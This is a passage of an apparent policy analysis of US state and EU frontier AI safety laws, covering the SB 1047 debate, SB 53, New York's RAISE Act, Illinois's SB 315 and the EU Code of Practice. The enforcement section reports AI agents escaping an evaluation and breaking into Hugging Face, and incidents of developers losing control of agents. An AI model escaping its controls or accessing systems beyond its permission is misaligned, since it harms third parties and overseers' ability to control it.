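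Y Combinator also claimed that the bill would encourage developers to leave California, because companies elsewhere would be "free from this burden". Wiener replied that the law would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill did not say this, and a16z was right that it did not require a developer to have any connection to the state. But it did not exempt out-of-state developers either, so a company could not have relied on moving to Texas to avoid the law.

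### Whether founders risked prison

According to Y Combinator's letter, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". No version of the bill provided for that. The April text required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. As Wiener pointed out, perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but mistaken prediction does not qualify. The April text also protected developers who wrongly certified in good faith that a model was harmless, if they reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until they met the other requirements.

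a16z described the risk more accurately in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview with one of its partners, which said that *misrepresenting* a model's capabilities could land a developer in jail. Its August letter added a reasonable objection. Officers would have to swear to judgements about how much harm a model might cause and how likely its safeguards were to fail. Their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, and the statements would become less useful to the state.

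In August, Wiener replaced the perjury clause with an ordinary statement of compliance. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the statement would be subject to existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. Some opponents had not kept up with the changes. In August, the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) still warned of "potential imprisonment" and quoted a passage about "hazardous capability" that legislators had deleted in June.

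### Responsibility for other people's modifications

The most serious objection concerned models altered by others. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August after the last major changes to the bill, a coalition of business groups compared it to a law that holds an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous car someone later builds around the engine. Their example was a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out.

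The bill did make the original developer partly responsible for versions of its model that others had modified. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor those versions posed an unreasonable risk, even after it no longer controlled the weights. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a third of the computing needed for the smallest covered model.

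The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that developers could guarantee safety over such a wide range. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data. According to OpenAI's own guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in GPT-4's reported training data. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the effects of small amounts of fine-tuning by strangers. The committee responded by letting officials adjust the threshold from 2027, once they knew more.

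The August amendments lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The bill also covered only harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. So the Chamber was wrong to suggest that liability would be automatic. In the Chamber's weapons example, the developer would be liable only if it had been careless and its model had made a real difference to the attack.

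One change that helped small companies did nothing for the original developer. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties under the final bill, and no agency could lower that figure. If a small modifier is exempt, though, either the original developer answers for the modified model or nobody does. The final text was muddled on this point. Read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which would have left out nearly all of them. This was probably a drafting mistake, because developers still had to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. A court might have needed years to settle the question, and the uncertainty would have been worst for companies that release their weights. (The EU has since written its own rules on modified models.)

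Wiener also described the liability as narrower than it was. He told Y Combinator and a16z in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill at that time allowed fines without any harm, and the final text still allowed them for an imminent threat.

### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

Opponents often said the bill required a "kill switch", which no developer of an open-weight model could provide. The April text supported this reading. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every device in the custody of "a person", without requiring that person to be the developer.

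Wiener said he had never intended that, and he narrowed the duty in early June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that the new text exempted models obtained under a licence available to everyone, as open-weight models usually are. Later that month legislators replaced this with a simpler but less clear definition, which referred to "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". a16z argued in August that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so a developer would still need to be able to shut down the original model everywhere.

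Downloaded copies outside the developer's control were probably exempt from the duty because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, although one clause read alone could plausibly suggest otherwise. Wiener told Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the duty ended once a model was no longer in the developer's possession. The final text removed the doubt by limiting the duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

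Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the kill-switch argument in *Fortune* that August. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely calls Li's claims false and reports that a16z had invested in her company. Li's reading was closer to the bill's wording at the time than Lovely's account suggests, though the most natural reading of the whole bill did not support hers. Her link to a16z is a reason to check her argument against the relevant definition in the bill, which anyone could do.

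In September an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto still warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". The better reason to think so was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, combined with developers' responsibility for derivatives; by then the shutdown duty was no longer a good reason. If testing showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company that could monitor its users might still have been able to sell access, but one planning to publish the weights would probably have had to keep them private.

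SB 1047 might have kept some of the most capable models closed. That would have been a real disadvantage for open-weight developers, but the bill's purpose was to prevent the release of dangerous models. The restriction would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and turned out to be dangerous. Developers could still have released smaller models freely, as well as large ones that stayed harmless after determined attempts to modify them. The claim that SB 1047 would end open-weight release was therefore false of the final bill.

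### Who stood where

The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed OpenAI and Meta among the opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk among the supporters. Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments and gave cautious support only after the August changes, telling Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

| Who | Position | Interest in the bill |
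|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Opposed | Their next large models would be covered |
| Meta | Opposed | The same, with more exposure because it released weights |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Its next large models would be covered |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Owned xAI, a newer developer that was also training large models |
| a16z and Y Combinator | Opposed | Invested in startups, a few of them large enough to be covered |
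| California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups | Opposed | Members included companies that had made the White House commitments |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | Supported | Did not represent a developer |

Three of the largest developers fought SB 1047, although it required little testing that leading developers had not already promised to do. If leading developers wanted safety rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals, most of them should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI's opposition is especially hard to reconcile with that motive, because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency only a year earlier, and SB 1047 did not require anyone's permission. OpenAI may have preferred a federal law, as the Chamber's coalition did. It may also have liked regulation less once it was a bill with audits and damages. Neither explanation suggests that it saw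 SB 1047 as a way to keep out competitors.

Anthropic could have benefited from the bill, since it already tested its models and the bill would have burdened Meta, whose free models competed with the access Anthropic sold. But Meta and Google were much larger than Anthropic, so burdening them would not have been a case of an established company shutting out smaller rivals. Anthropic would also have faced the same audits and lawsuits as they did, while companies below the threshold would have been exempt. Musk's support also suggests that the bill was not a way to shut out newcomers, since xAI was itself a newcomer trying to catch up and would have had to comply.

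One part of the bill did fit the usual account of regulatory capture. The April version would have required developers to follow "industry best practices", including the safety practices of companies with comparable models. Leading developers would in effect have set the standard for anyone who caught up with them, which is what Dickinson warns about. The final version would have required developers only to consider such practices. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could still have compared its safety protocol with those of its competitors, but the comparison would not have settled the case.

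The line-up better fits the other kind of capture, in which companies weaken or prevent a rule. Large companies argued that the bill would harm small ones. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to legislators that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). The Chamber's coalition, many of whose members had signed the White House commitments, told legislators in capital letters that the bill was "not limited to large developers". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the technology giants said little about the whistleblower protections, which would have let their own employees report dangers to the state.

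This does not show that large companies ran the startups' campaign. Y Combinator and a16z had their own reasons to object. Y Combinator's founders depended on other companies' models, and a16z had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, some of which might have grown past the threshold. Still, the veto spared the leading developers audits, lawsuits and a ban on dangerous releases, while a startup with a $5 million model gained almost nothing directly. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, whether that amounts to capture depends on whether the bill would have served the public.

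The August amendments removed a provision that might have helped small companies. It would have required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers, making it harder for a leading developer to favour its partners. Calvin wrote that startups as well as larger companies had complained about unintended consequences, so the removal was not simply a concession to the larger companies. The final bill kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to machines they could not afford, but the plan depended on funding that the legislature had not yet provided.

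### Newsom's objection to regulating by size

The bill did lose some votes because of the opposition. The Senate had approved an early version by 32 to 1 in May, Fortune (2024) reported. In late August the Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

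In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

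Newsom worried in general terms about curtailing innovation, but he adopted none of the specific claims that had dominated the summer's debate and did not mention startups, open source, perjury or the shutdown duty. He also rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

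The Chamber's coalition had made the same complaint about size a month earlier, when it called the bill both too broad and too narrow because cheaper models could also cause critical harm. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would harm startups, because a law that covered dangerous small models would bind more small developers. Wiener had set the $100 million threshold largely to spare them. Newsom proposed no other threshold and did not say who should bear the cost of a wider law.

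His point about use is sound for risks that depend on the setting, such as an AI system that decides who gets a loan, but less so for the harms in SB 1047. A general chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if most people use it to write emails, and a developer can test for that ability before anyone decides how to use the model. The objection to size is harder to answer because it depends on how closely danger follows training compute, and there was little evidence on that in 2024.

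After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study the question. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, left out the shutdown duty, yearly audits and fines based on computing cost. The law did keep the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

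## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the state, and those with the most revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not forbid the release of any model, however dangerous. Anthropic backed the bill, and David Sacks made his accusation against the company two weeks after Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

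### What each tier of developer owes

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more obligations. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, so X's advertising sales help put xAI in the upper tier, regardless of what xAI earns from its models.

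The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described each tier's duties in its 11 September analysis, two days before the legislature passed the bill.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a short report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to make contact | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
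| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it, review it yearly and justify any important change within 30 days |
| Models used inside the company | No separate report | Send the state a confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false claim about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false claim about following the framework |
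| Employees | Do not retaliate against protected whistleblowers | Run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it |
| Fine | None in the penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

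The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

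The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Older California law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but an engineer outside the safety team has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this gap to late amendments.

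The release report costs lower-tier developers almost nothing. They would put most of this information on a product page anyway, and they can include it in the technical document that usually accompanies a model. Even if legal review raised the cost to a hypothetical $50,000, that would be 0.05 percent of a $100 million training run. Noticing and investigating incidents could cost more, but a company that trains models of this size needs to be able to do that regardless.

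### How the bill changed in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener first wrote SB 53 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the recommendations of the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047, led that group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

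The July text applied to anyone who had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of revenue. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. It also required yearly independent audits from 2030, by which time it hoped there would be enough auditors. On 5 September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and created the lower tier.

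| Annual revenue of a developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Text of 8 July | After the committee's July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | All duties | None | Light duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2030 | Light duties |
| Over $500 million | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2030 | All remaining duties, no audits |

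The developers in the middle row gained most from the higher threshold. A company with sales of $300 million no longer had to write a safety framework or risk a fine. The smallest frontier developers did slightly worse in September than in July. The committee had exempted them completely, but the final law requires them to submit a short report and incident reports.

Most of the other September changes helped large companies. Only companies above the $500 million revenue threshold would have had to pay for audits, so only they saved money when legislators dropped the requirement. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The July text would have made assessments of models used inside a company public, but legislators replaced them with confidential summaries.

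Another amendment removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, which helped large developers. The July text covered all the general-purpose models of any developer that had trained at least one above 10²⁶ FLOP, so OpenAI or Google would have had to publish a report for each of its smaller models. The amendment made no difference to companies that had trained only small models, because the bill had never covered them.

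Small developers therefore benefited from the changes to who had to comply, while large developers benefited from the changes to the requirements. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill. If that was regulatory capture, it weakened the rule for everyone and did not raise any rival's costs.

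Legislators also took away the attorney general's power to update the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year from 2027, which only the legislature can adopt. This protects startups from having an official suddenly extend the law to them. However, if a cheap model turns out to be dangerous, the state will need a new statute before the law can cover its developer.

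### Who backed SB 53

Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Anthropic was the only leading developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. It announced its support on 8 September, three days after the amendments that removed the audits. In its letter, the company said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, while sparing smaller companies that were less likely to build powerful models.

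OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters or opponents. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law partly does this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules at least as strict as SB 53. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed this route to a common federal standard, and Meta called the law a positive step.

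The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, these three groups asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

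They also complained that the bill spared small developers. They wanted it to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build powerful models. The expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, partly because these might cover large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering only developers that also meet a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The group's other concern, that size thresholds could miss important developers, still applies.

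The trade groups behind the letter, which represent some of the largest technology companies, exaggerated when they said that the bill covered large models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Developers below that threshold have duties too. The groups mainly asked the state to put heavier duties on small developers, while Anthropic defended the exemption. Nothing else in the published record of SB 53 comes as close to a request to raise rivals' costs. But the letter doesn't prove that the groups wanted to hurt competitors, since they may have expected a wider bill to fail, and some of their members are small.

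### Sacks's accusation and the replies

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a conference speech. He compared himself to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark room, but who turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish more about the economic effects of their systems and about models that behave against their developers' wishes.

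Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a sophisticated "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

Clark answered that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and convinced it that a federal standard was important. Amodei published a longer statement a week after Sacks's post, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a venture capitalist with money in AI and was an early funder of OpenAI, so he was not a neutral observer.

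Amodei's point about customers applies only to startups that build products on Claude. A startup that trains a competing model is not mainly a customer, and Anthropic might well be glad to see it fail. The exemption is the better reply, because it leaves smaller competitors with light duties or none. Anthropic earned far more than $500 million in 2025, so it has to meet the heavier duties, as do much larger competitors including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

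Sacks also gave Anthropic too much credit for the law. Wiener had been working on the subject since early 2024, Newsom's experts supplied the design, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only five days before the final vote. The endorsement probably helped, since a governor worried about driving away an industry can point to a company in it that supports the bill. Clark's essay was meant to make people afraid, but he asked for disclosure, which is a poor way to keep competitors out of a market.

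Part of the accusation that these rules block competitors concerns the combined effect of state laws. If many states pass laws with different definitions and deadlines, a company has to follow all of them, which is easier with a large legal department. The federal campaign against state AI laws relies heavily on this argument. So far, the states that followed California have mostly copied its definitions, which keeps the extra cost down.

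### Whether the law set a safety floor

Most of the leading developers had published a safety framework before SB 53 existed. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had done so by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and completed it in August. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework therefore changed very little for any of them.

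They published reports on individual models less consistently. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August. SB 53 requires the report at or before release, so each of these companies would have had to change its practice for models above the compute threshold. Anthropic usually published its reports on release day and had less to change, though it still wrote a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025.

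Some duties were new to all developers. They had not previously sent the state regular summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and no state law had required them to report critical safety incidents. The largest change is that large developers must now follow their own frameworks. Anthropic argued in its letter that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models would be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. SB 53 makes it harder to do this quietly, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

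The law requires little because it sets no standard for the framework. A developer has to describe how it decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it does then, but it can choose its own criteria and response. It also has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. The attorney general therefore has more to enforce against a company that makes detailed promises than against one that promises little.

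Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models are covered, because the release report does not have to state the training compute. If OpenAI again released a model without a full report and said the model was below the threshold, the public would have to trust the company or estimate the compute.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. It adds that California still needs better evaluators and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report leaves the state to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

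Several of its contributors have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and whose doubts about compute thresholds appear above, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the report's authors, went to the state office that receives the incident reports. None of this shows that their advice was biased, and a state needs people who understand the technology. But Anderljung and colleagues worried about this kind of movement. Their "cooling off" periods would have covered officials but not outside advisers like Cuéllar.

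### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill in 2025, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

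The dispute was over when OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to instructions. The Midas Project said the framework required them for this model because OpenAI had rated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI said they were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the text was ambiguous. If the framework had been purely voluntary, this would have remained an argument between a company and its critics. Under SB 53, the attorney general can take the question to court and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also gives developers a reason to word future versions of their frameworks more loosely.

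A much more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

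*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under the law's definitions, the harm was too small, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models comes closest to applying because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to show both that they deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe materially increased.

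The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have been much easier to apply. It covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", as well as deception that did not increase the risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed both clauses in September to address the opposition's concerns. The narrower wording spared developers some paperwork, but ten months later it left California with no clear right to a report on the most important AI incident up to that point.

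On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), which summarizes the complaint, lists the legal grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's public nuisance rules.

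Under the older laws, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. But the fines in the suit are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. They would total $3.5 million if a court counted each agent's part in the attack as one violation by each defendant, though that is only a guess at how it might count.

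Bonta also says that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these claims. If the incident count is right, the state learned of most of these incidents through subpoenas, despite having a law meant to inform it about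 dangerous models.

Four non-profit groups had already sued that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so private groups have to sue under another law.

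The public still knows little about how well developers comply with the less visible duties. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature anonymised reports on incidents, and the attorney general must send anonymised reports on whistleblowers.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two days after Bonta sued, the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

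### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. That version was stricter and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The earlier New York text had based them on the cost of training.

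New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, paid for by fees on large developers. But the final law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

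A company without staff on call at weekends could struggle to meet the short deadline, but a developer with revenue over $500 million can afford them. The rewriting also fits the pattern in California, where the industry got weaker duties and small developers got a higher threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law that Hochul signed, while asking for a federal one. But Leading the Future, a political fund with money from a16z and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the act.

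### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them. California had dropped such a requirement, and New York does not impose one either. The three laws otherwise have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

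Davis Wright Tremaine also says that Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California because it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employees who use it. California's law already requires both, so the difference is smaller than the firm suggests. Like California, Illinois prevents its cities from passing their own rules for frontier models, so developers of any size don't have to follow local rules as well.

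The audits make SB 315 the strongest of the three laws as a minimum safety standard. Under SB 53, a developer judges whether it has followed its own framework, and the public hears of a violation only if an employee or a watchdog notices one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have looked at evidence that the Midas Project never saw. However, auditors still judge a company against its own promises, and few auditors are experienced. In 2025, California's legislators thought the profession would need until 2030 to grow.

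An audit is another fixed cost, but small developers escape it because Illinois requires one only of large frontier developers.

OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws until the country in effect has a single rule. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which also required audits but went much further. Matching laws suit a company that sells in every state, because it can prepare one framework and one set of reports for all of them. They would also suit a smaller competitor that grew past $500 million, because it would not have to learn a different law in each state.

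The idea also has support outside the industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

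## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

OpenAI asked California in August 2025 to treat signatories of the EU's Code of Practice as compliant with SB 53, only weeks after it had signed the Code. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding under the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that neglect those duties. Campaigners say big American companies used privileged access to weaken the Code, while European executives say the rules hold back Europe's developers.

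### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

The Act's duties apply to "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models carry "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a provider can contest this for a particular model, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

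The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain whom the Act covers. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with 7 billion parameters passes that threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the basic duties apply to many small developers. The guidelines also set out when someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider.

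The Code explains how providers can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the Commission, signing gives a company less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

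A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties, but has to work out its own way of meeting them and defend it to the regulator. Unlike Google, a small developer with one lawyer probably can't afford to do that, so it may well gain more from the code's ready-made procedure.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

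### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory first writes a safety framework, as in California, but the EU prescribes much more of its contents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's text, lists the requirements. The developer must divide each main risk into tiers, explain which tiers it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing models. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model's release.

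During training, the developer runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. The assessment must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

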